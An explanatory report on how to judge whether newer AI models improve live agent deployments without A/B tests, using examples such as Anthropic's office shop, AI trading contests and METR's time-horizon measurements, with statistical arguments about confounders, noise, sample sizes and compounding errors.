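# Judging whether AI models have improved from live deployments without A/B tests

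## What a live deployment can compare, and what an A/B test adds

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had an AI shopkeeper run a small shop in its San Francisco office. During the project, the company replaced the underlying model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a negative profit margin then largely disappeared. But Anthropic had also rewritten the shopkeeper's instructions, given it new tools and an AI manager, and opened more locations, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the new models.

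When someone swaps a newer model into an AI system that already does real work, it is hard to tell without an A/B test whether the new model is better. In this report, an *agent* is an AI model that takes a series of actions with tools to pursue a goal, such as running a shop by looking up suppliers, setting prices and answering customers. A *model version* is one release of the underlying model, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. The *scaffold* is everything around the model that shapes its behaviour, including instructions, tools, memory and helper agents. In a *live deployment*, the agent acts on real people, money or systems rather than in a test environment. A *run* is one agent's continuous history from a starting state to an outcome, so a shop that opens in March and closes in December is one run, however many sales it makes.

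### The missing comparison

Measuring what an upgrade did for a shop requires knowing what the old version would have earned in the same weeks, with the same customers and tools. The shop's books show only what the old version earned earlier and what the new version earned later.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a shop makes $200 a week in spring under the old version and $500 a week in autumn under the new one. The difference of $300 has two parts:

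(new version in autumn − old version in autumn) + (old version in autumn − old version in spring)

The first bracket is the effect of the upgrade. The second is what would have changed anyway, through better tools, a busier office or customers growing tired of haggling. The shop's books are equally consistent with the old version making $450 or $550 a week in autumn. If it would have made $450, the upgrade added $50 a week. If it would have made $550, the upgrade cost the shop $50 a week, even though profits more than doubled.

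A *confounder* is something that changed along with the model version and could itself explain the result. Some confounders are deliberate, like a new inventory tool, and others are unplanned. Larger records have them too. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23% in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. But the median daily spending on coding agents among the company's researchers also rose, from $1,500 in September to $2,400 in October. The higher success rate may come from better models or from researchers spending more on each task, and the two percentages alone cannot separate these explanations.

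### What random assignment supplies

An *A/B test* randomly assigns cases to the old or new version over the same period. For example, a company whose support agent handles 10,000 customer requests a month could send each request to either version with equal probability. Each request gets only one version's answer, so the company still can't see how the other version would have done on that request. But because the assignment doesn't depend on how hard the request is or how patient the customer is, the two groups are similar on average in everything except the version that served them, including things nobody recorded. The old version's results can therefore be used to estimate how it would have done on the new version's requests, and the difference between the two groups' average results estimates the average effect of the upgrade. Chance still leaves some imbalance between the groups, which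 shrinks as the number of separately assigned cases grows.

A single shop cannot do this because it has one fridge, one bank balance and one set of regular customers. The owner could let the coin assign each customer to a version, but both versions would still share the same stock and cash. If the old version gave away the snacks on Monday, the new one would have none to sell on Tuesday. Customers would also soon compare the prices each version had quoted them. The results from the old version's customers would therefore no longer show what happens without the new version.

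A second shop does not help much either. If a coin toss decides which shop gets the new model and which gets the old one, the shop in the busier building will probably earn more, whichever model it has. Random assignment evens out such differences only across many shops. Bringing the old model back afterwards means testing it in different weeks, with the stock and reputation the new model left.

An A/B test isolates the effect of the new model only when both groups have the same scaffold. If the group with the new model also gets new instructions, the test measures the combined effect of the model and the instructions.

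### Three claims that a good result can support

Reports about live deployments often don't distinguish between three claims: that this deployment did better, that the new model version caused the improvement, and that models in general are improving.

Showing that a deployment did better requires accurate accounts and the same measure of profit before and after. Showing that the new version caused the gain also requires an estimate of what the old version would have earned over the same period. Showing that models in general are improving requires evidence from many versions and many kinds of work, and one shop contributes very little of it. Any one of these claims can be true when the others are false. A shop's profit may rise because of an inventory tool while its new model adds nothing, or a better model may arrive just as the office empties for the summer and revenue falls. Models may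 also improve over several years even if one release does worse in a particular shop.

A dispute about Anthropic's own research shows how much harder it is to establish cause. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated from inside the company how much AI was speeding up AI research there. According to the commentator Ramez Naam's November 2026 essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, METR estimated that Anthropic's internal index of model capability rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and thought that by October 2026 most of this speed-up probably came from research done with AI help. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. The cause is hard to settle because there is no version of Anthropic without AI assistance to compare it with over the same period.

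Even with inside access, METR could not settle the matter, because much of the confidential evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning on the most important point.

Claims about cause also differ in how many upgrades they cover. A *step change* is a jump in capability that arrives with one model version. *Cumulative improvement* is the combined effect of small gains over several versions. If each of five upgrades raises a shop's profit by 5%, the total gain is about 28%. If the shop's revenue varies by a fifth from week to week, a 5% gain is very hard to see, so failing to find a step change is poor evidence that nothing improved. The 28% gain may show up in a long enough record,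 but a longer record leaves more time for confounders such as new tools, staff or customers. A visible rise over two years is also poor evidence about any one release.

### Why fixed tests do not settle the question

Fixed tests are better than live deployments for comparing model versions, because they give every version the same tasks from the same starting point, as many times as the tester can afford. People still turn to live results because fixed tests run out of hard tasks as models improve, and because they leave out much of what makes real work difficult.

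In 2026, the shortage of hard tasks affected METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to a few very slow attempts than an ordinary average would. The AI agent then attempts each task six times independently, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are for people, not how long the agent worked.

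To locate the crossing point, METR needs tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks it completes. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and METR's confidence interval for that model ran from 5 to 66 hours, as the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out in April 2026. With so few failures, the analysts' choices have more effect on the estimate. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Those tasks could not reliably rank two model versions that both exceed 16 hours, even if they differed a good deal.

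Higher reliability standards make the shortage worse. METR (2026) estimated in a January note that measuring a 99% time horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a flawless agent would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

The 16-hour limit applies to one set of tasks, which METR has since extended. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November 2026, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026),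 citing The Information, reports that the best models can complete tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures are second-hand and deserve some caution. Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Such tasks need human graders, which makes them slow and expensive to repeat for every new release.

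Longer tasks can still differ from real work. METR designs its time-horizon tasks to be self-contained, with clear criteria that software can score, whereas most real work draws on earlier conversations and knowledge of the project. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when graders judge the work as a whole. METR adds in its January note that most human tasks lasting months require collaboration, while none of its own tasks do. In a shop, customers bargain and mistakes can cost money weeks later. Anthropic gave this as part of its reason for opening one, saying that simulations "only get you so far".

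The size of the gap between tests and real work is uncertain. Naam calculates from company records that agents succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his own adjustment, and about nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks would give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the difference arises because METR times people who are new to a project. Naam repeats an estimate that an expert in the particular field may need as little as a tenth of that time, which would still leave a factor of three or four to explain. The company records also have no comparison group, so they show how agents perform at work but not how much any one upgrade contributed. One contributor to the forum discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* lists such observational data among several possible replacements for the time horizon. Using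 it that way would bring back the confounders that a fixed test removes.

### How companies evaluate the agents they deploy

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams that had agents in production or in pilots, and a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom described systems at one of those stages. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark, meaning a curated set of tasks with expected outputs, and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring instead. The count doesn't separate these methods, so a team that only watches for complaints after an upgrade is grouped with one that assigns cases at random. The sample also leans towards the researchers' professional networks and teams that were willing to talk, so the results may make the industry's practices look better than they are.

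Of the 31 respondents who answered the question on evaluation methods, 74% have experts, operators or users check the agent's output, and 52% have a language model grade it, often alongside a person. Human review makes agents safer to use, but it also makes upgrades harder to judge, because the company measures the combined work of the agent and the reviewer. If reviewers become stricter and catch more mistakes in the month of an upgrade, the new model looks better than it is.

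Interviewees described several obstacles. In regulated fields there is little public data, and some teams spent months collecting and labelling examples. Others tailor the agent to each client, so no common test fits. Feedback can also be slow. A team with an insurance agent learns of errors through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals. A two-week A/B test of that agent would end before many of the losses appeared, so it would have to measure something faster, such as how often reviewers accept the output. In addition, 26% of respondents say that no meaningful baseline exists, and only 39% compare their agent with existing software or human work.

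Pan and colleagues found that prompts, scaffolds and evaluations become tied to the behaviour of one model, so a newer model can break a working agent. One team keeps older models running alongside the new ones for this reason. An A/B test that gives both models the old scaffold shows whether a company should swap the model today and change nothing else, but it may underestimate a model that needs different instructions. If the new model gets a new scaffold, the test measures their combined effect but not how much the model contributed. A company with enough traffic can test all four combinations of old and new model with old and new scaffold, and find out whether the new instructions would have helped the old model just as much. About a quarter of the deployed systems in the survey serve tens of thousands of users a day or more and could attempt this, while another 43% serve only hundreds.

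## How much a single outcome can show

Two runs of the same agent can end very differently even with the same model, tools and customers, so some of the gap between an old version's run and a new version's run is chance. An A/B test reduces the effect of chance by averaging over many cases, while a single shop or trading account gives only one result per version.

### Chance variation in an unchanged agent

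A language model produces text piece by piece, usually picking each piece at random from several likely ones. A setting called the *temperature* controls the amount of randomness. An agent reads its own earlier output before each new step, so a small early difference can lead to a quite different plan. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten runs of each of six combinations of model and scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Runs of the same combination often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and success rates varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Their standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, where the model should always pick the most likely piece. Small differences in how the hardware does the calculations can change the output, according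 to *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026).

*CausalOdyssey* (2026) includes what amounts to a placebo test of its system, which ranks possible diagnoses for patients with rare diseases. The researchers reran the system on 624 patients, each time removing a component that runs only after the ranking is finished. Removing such a component cannot affect the ranking, yet the share of patients whose correct diagnosis came first changed by up to 2.4 points. The largest change was an increase, which could be mistaken for evidence that the system worked better without the component.

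Other tests find less noise. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), scores from three complete repeats had standard deviations of 1.21 points for one model and 0.70 for another, too small to change their ranking. But each score is an average over many tasks, so lucky and unlucky results largely cancel out, and scores on single tasks vary far more. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), the same Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, while Gemini scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70.

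An example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how much averaging matters. If an agent's chances of success are spread evenly between 0% and 100% across tasks, its score on a typical single task has a standard deviation of about 41 points over repeated runs. Its average score on a benchmark of 500 such tasks has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. A shop's profit for the year is closer to the single task, because it is the outcome of one long sequence of events.

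### How many runs an upgrade needs

The number of runs needed to detect an upgrade's effect depends on how large the effect is compared with the noise:

runs per version = 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ true difference)²

The standard deviation here is the spread of results between runs of an unchanged version, and the true difference is the average change from the upgrade. The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that both versions are equally noisy. It gives the number of runs needed for *80% power at the 5% level*, which means that the analyst would detect the true difference 80% of the time, and would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time if the versions were equally good.

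The 15.7 comes from the normal distribution. With *n* runs per version, the difference between the two averages has a standard error (its own standard deviation) of √(2/*n*) times the standard deviation of one run. To be significant at the 5% level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 standard errors in total. Solving for *n* gives 2 × 2.80², or about 15.7, times the squared ratio of one run's standard deviation to the true difference. Miller gives a more general formula that also covers repeated answers to the same question.

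For an upgrade that raises profit by half a standard deviation, the formula gives 15.7 × 2², or about 63 runs per version. If each run lasts three months, a company that can operate only one shop at a time needs more than 31 years to complete the 126 runs for both versions. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs. If the standard deviation of a shop's weekly revenue is a fifth of its average, a 5% gain is a quarter of a standard deviation, so detecting it takes about 250 weeks under each version. Even that estimate assumes the weeks are independent, but one bad purchase can depress a shop's sales for months.

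With one run per version, the true difference would have to be about four standard deviations to give 80% power. The analyst couldn't estimate the standard deviation from those two runs and would have to take it from elsewhere. Noise measured on the old version may not apply to the new one, since *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) finds that the stability of results varies with task difficulty and model capability.

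Small comparisons also exaggerate the gains they find. Suppose the true gain is half a standard deviation, and the analyst knows the standard deviation. With one run of each version, the results must differ by 2.77 standard deviations to pass the 5% level, so any gain that passes looks at least five and a half times as large as it is. About one in six of the differences that pass will wrongly favour the old version.

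Running both versions on the same cases reduces noise, because whatever makes a case hard for both cancels out when the analyst compares results case by case. If the two versions' results have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the number of runs needed. Miller recommends such paired comparisons wherever possible, but they can still require a lot of data. In one of his examples, detecting a three-percentage-point difference takes 969 questions.

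### What one win is worth

A single comparison still provides some evidence, and we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much. Suppose the new version is either unchanged or better by half the standard deviation of a single run. In a comparison of one run each, the new version wins 50% of the time if nothing has changed and 64% of the time if it is better. The second figure isn't higher because both runs are noisy, which makes the standard deviation of their difference 1.41 times that of one run.

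Someone who starts with a 50% belief in the gain and then sees the new version win should update to

(0.5 × 0.64) ÷ (0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.50) ≈ 56%

A loss would lower the belief to about 42%. Twelve wins in a row would raise it to just under 95%, but a version with this gain still loses 36% of its comparisons. With the expected mix of wins and losses, raising the belief from 50% to 95% takes about 76 comparisons.

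Larger gains are easier to confirm, but even if an improved version always won, one win would raise a 50% belief that the model had improved to only 67%, because an unchanged version wins half the time. The size of the win adds some information. For the gain of half a standard deviation, a win by two standard deviations raises the belief to about 61%.

The starting belief matters more than the single result. Someone who already thinks the new version has an 80% chance of being better, perhaps because it did well on fixed tests, moves to about 84% after a win.

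### Showing that something is possible

One success is enough to disprove the claim that AI agents cannot do a task, such as negotiating a discount with a supplier without human help. But it is weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed again. After one success in one attempt, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. The lower end is 2.5% because an agent with that success rate would still succeed on its first attempt one time in 40.

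One failure gives an interval from 0% to 97.5% for the success rate. It shows that the agent doesn't always succeed, but few people claim that it does. An old version that failed once and a new version that succeeded once could have the same success rate, anywhere from 2.5% to 97.5%.

Selective reporting weakens the evidence further. If 100 teams each try something that works 2.5% of the time, there is a 92% chance that at least one succeeds, and the public may hear only about the successes. A reported success still proves that the task is possible, but the interval no longer applies, because it is valid only if someone would have reported a failure too.

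A single success shows ability only when luck is an unlikely explanation. An agent that finds a correct proof of a hard theorem has shown that it can prove the theorem. Making a profit over two weeks of trading shows much less, since people who trade at random often do too.

If an agent has had no failures in *n* independent trials, the *rule of three* gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/*n* on its failure rate. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Thirty refunds without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%, and showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 without a failure. The same rule gives an upper limit on the success rate of an agent that has never succeeded. The approximation is poor below about 20 trials.

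The trials must also be independent. An agent that handles 300 requests from ten regular customers faces much less variety than one that serves 300 strangers. Miller measured a similar effect on a reading test with several questions about each passage, where allowing for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large.

### Trading contests with real money

Live trading contests give several AI models the same task over the same weeks and end with a clear ranking. The start-up Nof1 ran the first season of one such contest, Alpha Arena, in October and November 2025, and described the design during the season in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. Six models received $10,000 each to trade contracts on the prices of six cryptocurrencies. They could bet on prices rising or falling and use leverage to take positions larger than the money in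 their accounts. Every two to three minutes, each model received market data and the state of its account, then opened a position, closed one or waited. All six had the same instructions and no access to news.

The season lasted about 17 days. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives final balances shared by Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese review of the contests, gives different figures for four of the models:

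| Model | Return, from ForkLog's balances | Return, according to Sina |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22% | +22% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +5% | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −42% | −31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −46% | −57% |
| Grok 4 | −58% | −45% |
| GPT-5 | −59% | −63% |

Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* also puts GPT-5's loss at 63%. The accounts list the same top three and the same last place, but rank Gemini and Grok in opposite order.

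Standard financial statistics show how little 17 days can reveal about skill. The *Sharpe ratio* is a trader's return above the risk-free rate, divided by the volatility of the returns. The *t-statistic* measures how many standard errors the average return lies above the risk-free rate, and a value of about 2 corresponds to the 5% level. The two are related by

t-statistic = annual Sharpe ratio × √(years observed)

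A trader with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 therefore needs about four years to reach an expected t-statistic of 2. Even then, half of all traders with that ratio would fall short through bad luck, and an 80% chance of reaching 2 takes nearly eight years. After 17 days, the same trader's expected t-statistic is about 0.2. A model would need an annual Sharpe ratio above 9 to reach 2 in that time. Leverage does not raise the Sharpe ratio, because it multiplies returns and volatility equally.

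Many decisions can amount to a single bet, so counting decisions can overstate how much evidence a record contains. In an example from Nof1, Claude evaluated one bitcoin position 443 times in a row over almost 16 hours and held it each time. Over those hours, its total return rose from 3% to 23%. Just before the sale, Claude's positions were worth about seven times its account, so a 1% fall in the coins' prices would have cost it about 7% of its money. If the contest had ended that night, Claude would have finished with a large profit instead of a loss of 31% or more.

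Trading in the same market removes less noise from the comparison when the models trade differently. Claude rarely bet on falling prices, while Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini often did. The same price movement could help one model and hurt another, so part of the ranking may reflect which models' trading habits suited those weeks. Sina points out that the season did not compare the models with simply holding bitcoin, which would have helped separate the effect of their trading decisions from the market's movement.

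In late November 2025, Nof1 began a follow-up called Season 1.5. Eight models competed in four parallel contests of about two weeks, trading contracts that track US technology stocks with $10,000 per model in each contest. One contest had standard rules, one required defensive trading, one showed the models their rivals' results, and one allowed high leverage. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* reports that only six of the 32 results were profitable and that the models together lost about a third of the money. Grok 4.20 won, making a profit in all four contests and gaining 12% on average, according to a post by Azhang in ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*.

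Grok 4 lost around half its money, and its successor won the next season. These results are weak evidence that the upgrade improved the model, because the market, assets, rules and competitors also changed, and each version traded in only one period.

Grok 4.20's four profits are harder to dismiss as luck than a single profit would be. If all 32 results had been independent, each with a six-in-32 chance of a profit, the chance that any of the eight models would profit in all four contests would have been about 1%. But the results were not independent, because the contests covered the same stocks in the same two weeks. A habit that happened to suit those two weeks could have produced all four profits. Trading infrequently, which saves on fees, may be one such habit. In the contest that showed rivals' results, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418.

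Nof1 itself warned during the first season that "early successes may be the result of luck", listed the short period and small sample among the contest's flaws, and said that rankings had varied between its own runs. It considers the models' behaviour more informative than the ranking. In trial runs before the season, Qwen consistently took the largest positions and Gemini traded most often. Studying behaviour is a more reasonable use of a short contest, because a model makes many decisions about size and timing in one run but has only one final balance.

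Even a model's behaviour may not carry over to other conditions. Qwen made 43 trades in the whole first season, according to Sina, and more than a thousand in one contest of the next. Nof1 also found the models highly sensitive to small changes in their instructions. When it listed prices from newest to oldest, several models read them as oldest to newest despite explicit notes about the order. A habit seen under one set of instructions may therefore depend on those instructions as well as on the model.

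The scaffold can affect results more than the model does. *When Agents Trade* (2025) compares four trading agents built on different models in live stock and cryptocurrency markets, and finds that outcomes vary less with the choice of model than with the design of the agent. Azhang told Business Standard that language models "can't really make money by themselves" and need an elaborate scaffold to have a chance. His company plans to offer a platform where users can build their own trading agents, so he has an interest in that conclusion.

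Results across many contests are better evidence about the typical model than about the best one. Business Standard reports that the blog Flat Circle tracked 11 arenas, and at least one model made money in each. With several models in each arena, luck alone would often produce a winner. The median model made money in only two of the 11, which is better evidence and suggests that most of these agents lose money. But the arenas are not 11 independent tests if they use the same models in the same markets.

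Longer contests have started to appear. *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* describes one in which the University of Hong Kong's business school ran agents based on GPT, Claude, Gemini and other models in live currency markets under identical conditions. HKU calls the first six weeks a snapshot and plans to continue. Over six weeks, a trader would still need a Sharpe ratio of about 6 to expect a t-statistic of 2. Nof1 also plans a longer second season with more control groups, but the season had not begun by late November 2026, according to Sina. Nof1 intends to give the models web search and more time to reason, so better results would not show that newer models trade better.

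Repeating the same contest with the same model would show how much of a ranking is due to chance, but few organisers do this. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) notes that existing trading benchmarks largely do not measure the randomness of the models' decisions.

A task with many separate outcomes can provide more evidence in the same time. The investment firm Intelligent Alpha asks ten models to predict companies' earnings, and its founder told Business Standard that the models tend to improve with every release. In the fourth quarter of 2025, ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time. If its predecessor's rate were 60%, distinguishing the two would take about 560 independent forecasts from each version. A firm can collect forecasts far faster than complete trading histories. However, companies that report in the same quarter share the same economy, so 560 forecasts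 from one quarter would provide less evidence than 560 independent ones.

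## How earlier decisions shape later results

When an agent runs a shop, each decision changes the situation in which it makes the next one, whereas predicting one company's earnings has no effect on the next prediction. An oversized order uses up cash that could have paid for a better one, and a rude reply can lose a customer for good. Small differences in reliability therefore compound over many steps, early choices restrict later ones, and a new model version starts from the situation the old version left.

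### Compounding

Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes the task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. At 99.5% per step, it completes the task 61% of the time. An upgrade that raised per-step accuracy by half a percentage point could therefore raise a company's success rate on such tasks by 24 points, but on ten-step tasks it would raise success only from 90% to 95%. A large rise in success on long tasks may reflect only a small improvement in the model's accuracy at each step.

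Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation around to find how long a task an agent can complete. If *p* is the reliability per step and *s* is the required success rate, the longest task has *H* steps, where *p* to the power *H* equals *s*. Taking logarithms gives

*H* = ln(*s*) ÷ ln(*p*)

For a 50% success rate, *H* is 69 steps if each step is 99% reliable and 138 steps if each is 99.5% reliable. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task an agent can complete, so that length can keep growing after scores on short tests level off near 100%. In one of Sinha and colleagues' tests, models looked up numbers in a list and added them in a single turn. GPT-5 could handle 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could handle 432. If the steps were independent, those results would imply per-step reliability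 of 99.99% and 99.95%.

The jump in completed tasks is easier to see than the gain per step, but it takes about as much data to establish. With 80% power at the 5% level, detecting a rise in task completion from 37% to 61% requires about 64 complete tasks per version, or up to 6,400 steps. Detecting a rise in per-step success from 99% to 99.5% requires about 4,700 separately scored steps per version.

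### Whether the risk of failure stays constant

These calculations assume that the risk of failure is the same at every step. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) fitted a similar model to METR's early time-horizon data. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would take to do the task. Each agent has a *half-life*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the task length squares the success rate. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would therefore complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

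The model predicts that the task length for 80% success is ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.5), about 32%, of the length for 50% success. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered close given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents at the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes. People did better on long tasks than a constant risk would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their rate was above 20%.

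In February 2026, Ord changed his mind after a new analysis of METR's data added a second parameter, *k*, which lets the risk change with time:

success rate = exp(−(*t*/*c*)ᵏ)

Here *t* is the length of the task and *c* sets the scale. The risk of failure is constant if *k* is 1, falls during the task if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. The estimates of *k* were about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord concluded that an agent's risk of failure probably falls as it works. *k* matters most when a user needs high reliability. If an agent has a 50% horizon of ten hours, its 99% horizon is about nine minutes when *k* is 1, but only about half a minute when *k* is 0.6. METR's curve fits slightly better than the one with *k* and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long, so Ord considers such horizons deeply uncertain.

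The same data can also make a constant risk look like a falling one, because some tasks are riskier than others. If half the tasks are easy, with a half-life of four hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes, an agent would complete about 55% of the one-hour tasks and 38% of the two-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant risk, the agent would complete only 30% of the two-hour tasks (55% squared). The risk would therefore seem to fall after the first hour, even though it never changes within any task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the curves behind the new estimates are compatible with a falling, constant or rising risk.

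Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the risk of failure changes as a task goes on. If the risk is constant, an agent should succeed in both of two runs of a two-hour task as often as it completes one four-hour task, because the total hours of risk are the same. If the risk falls during a task, the agent should do better on the four-hour task, because the second half is safer than a fresh start. If the risk rises, it should do worse. This comparison assumes that repeated runs are independent and that long tasks are not inherently riskier per minute than short ones.

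Zhao applied this method to METR's records and found no model whose risk clearly fell. The risk appeared to rise for the five most capable models in the older of two data releases. In the newer release, this rise no longer appeared for tasks whose length METR had measured by timing people. An apparent rise could also mean that longer tasks are harder for agents in ways not reflected in how long they take people. METR's data therefore do not show whether an agent that has run a shop safely for a month is less likely to fail the next month.

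### Agents that see their own mistakes

Because an agent rereads its own earlier output, past mistakes may lead it to make more. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a deliberately simple task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned each five-letter word a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its attempts.

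Either the growing length of the text or the mistakes in it could explain the decline. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong. With an error-free history, the largest models were still almost perfectly accurate at turn 100, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Larger models handled long text better, but they did not handle a history full of errors better.

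The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. These models did not refer to their earlier answers in their reasoning. The problem may therefore be smaller for reasoning models, although an agent that runs a shop often has to rely on its earlier work.

In tests from 2026, seeing earlier mistakes lowered the performance of some models but not others. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), models' performance fell by 10–42% after they saw one earlier mistake and by 24–62% after they saw five. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) reports that small coding models lost 6.1 percentage points when they saw their own failed program, while seeing solutions to other tasks did no harm. The loss disappeared in a 7-billion-parameter model, which is still small by current standards.

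Experiments that plant mistakes may also exaggerate how large the effect is in ordinary use. According to *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026), such experiments mostly measure whether models repeat actions they would not otherwise have taken. When the model was likely to make the failed move anyway, seeing a record of the failure made it less likely to repeat the move, though it often still did.

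A single failure rate can also hide differences between skills. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models made more errors recognising repeated records as the task grew longer, but made none keeping a running count. They did miscount when the experimenters inserted irrelevant text before each step. A shop agent with a similar weakness might add up its sales correctly after months of work but pay the same invoice twice.

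### Agents that repair their mistakes

The success rates of 37% and 61% are based on the assumption that the agent never repairs a mistake. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 recordings of agents using websites and desktop software and identified 1,403 errors. The agents repaired 725 of these without help, typically within two or three steps.

Two of the model versions in the study also ran Anthropic's shop. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6% of its errors and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9%. The gap was about the same on tasks where both versions made errors. Sonnet 4.5 also made fewer errors, about 1.0 per recording compared with 1.9. As a result, unrepaired errors fell by about two-thirds, from an average of 1.05 per recording to 0.35.

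Better repair can look like a large gain in accuracy. Two versions that both make mistakes in 1% of steps, but repair them at the rates of these two models, would complete 58% and 71% of 100-step tasks if any unrepaired mistake made the task fail.

Repairing only some errors seems to help little. In Duan and colleagues' recordings that contained errors, agents completed 60% of tasks when they repaired every error, 18% when they repaired some and 21% when they repaired none. Agents that repaired every error may have done better partly because easier tasks produce errors that are easier to fix.

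The researchers also suggest that agents learn from repairs within a task. After repairing one error, agents repaired 76% of later errors of the same type, but errors that recur may be easier to fix. Agents repaired 57% of later errors of all types, only slightly more than their overall rate of 52%.

Weaker models recover from a much smaller share of their mistakes. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small model, recovered from only about 19% of its faulty steps in two tests of tool use. Most mistakes in such tests are also easy to undo, since the agent can reopen a page or correct a cell, but a business agent makes many choices that it cannot easily reverse.

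### Lock-in

*Lock-in* occurs when an early choice determines which options the agent has later. A shop might sign a one-year contract with the first supplier that replies, set an opening price that customers come to expect, or hire a manager who then chooses the other staff.

Lock-in can make a chance event affect results for months. An agent might pick at random between two suppliers that look equally good, and later discover that one charges $1.00 a can and the other $1.10. If the shop sells 500 cans a week at $1.50 each, it earns $250 a week with the cheaper supplier and $200 with the more expensive one. When the old version runs one shop and the new version runs another, a lucky choice of supplier can make the new version look 25% better every week for a year. The consistency of the gap is not evidence that either model is better, because every week's result depends on the same choice.

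### Why a longer run may not help

The result of each decision in a run can be treated as the sum of three parts:

result = the version's true average + run effect + decision noise

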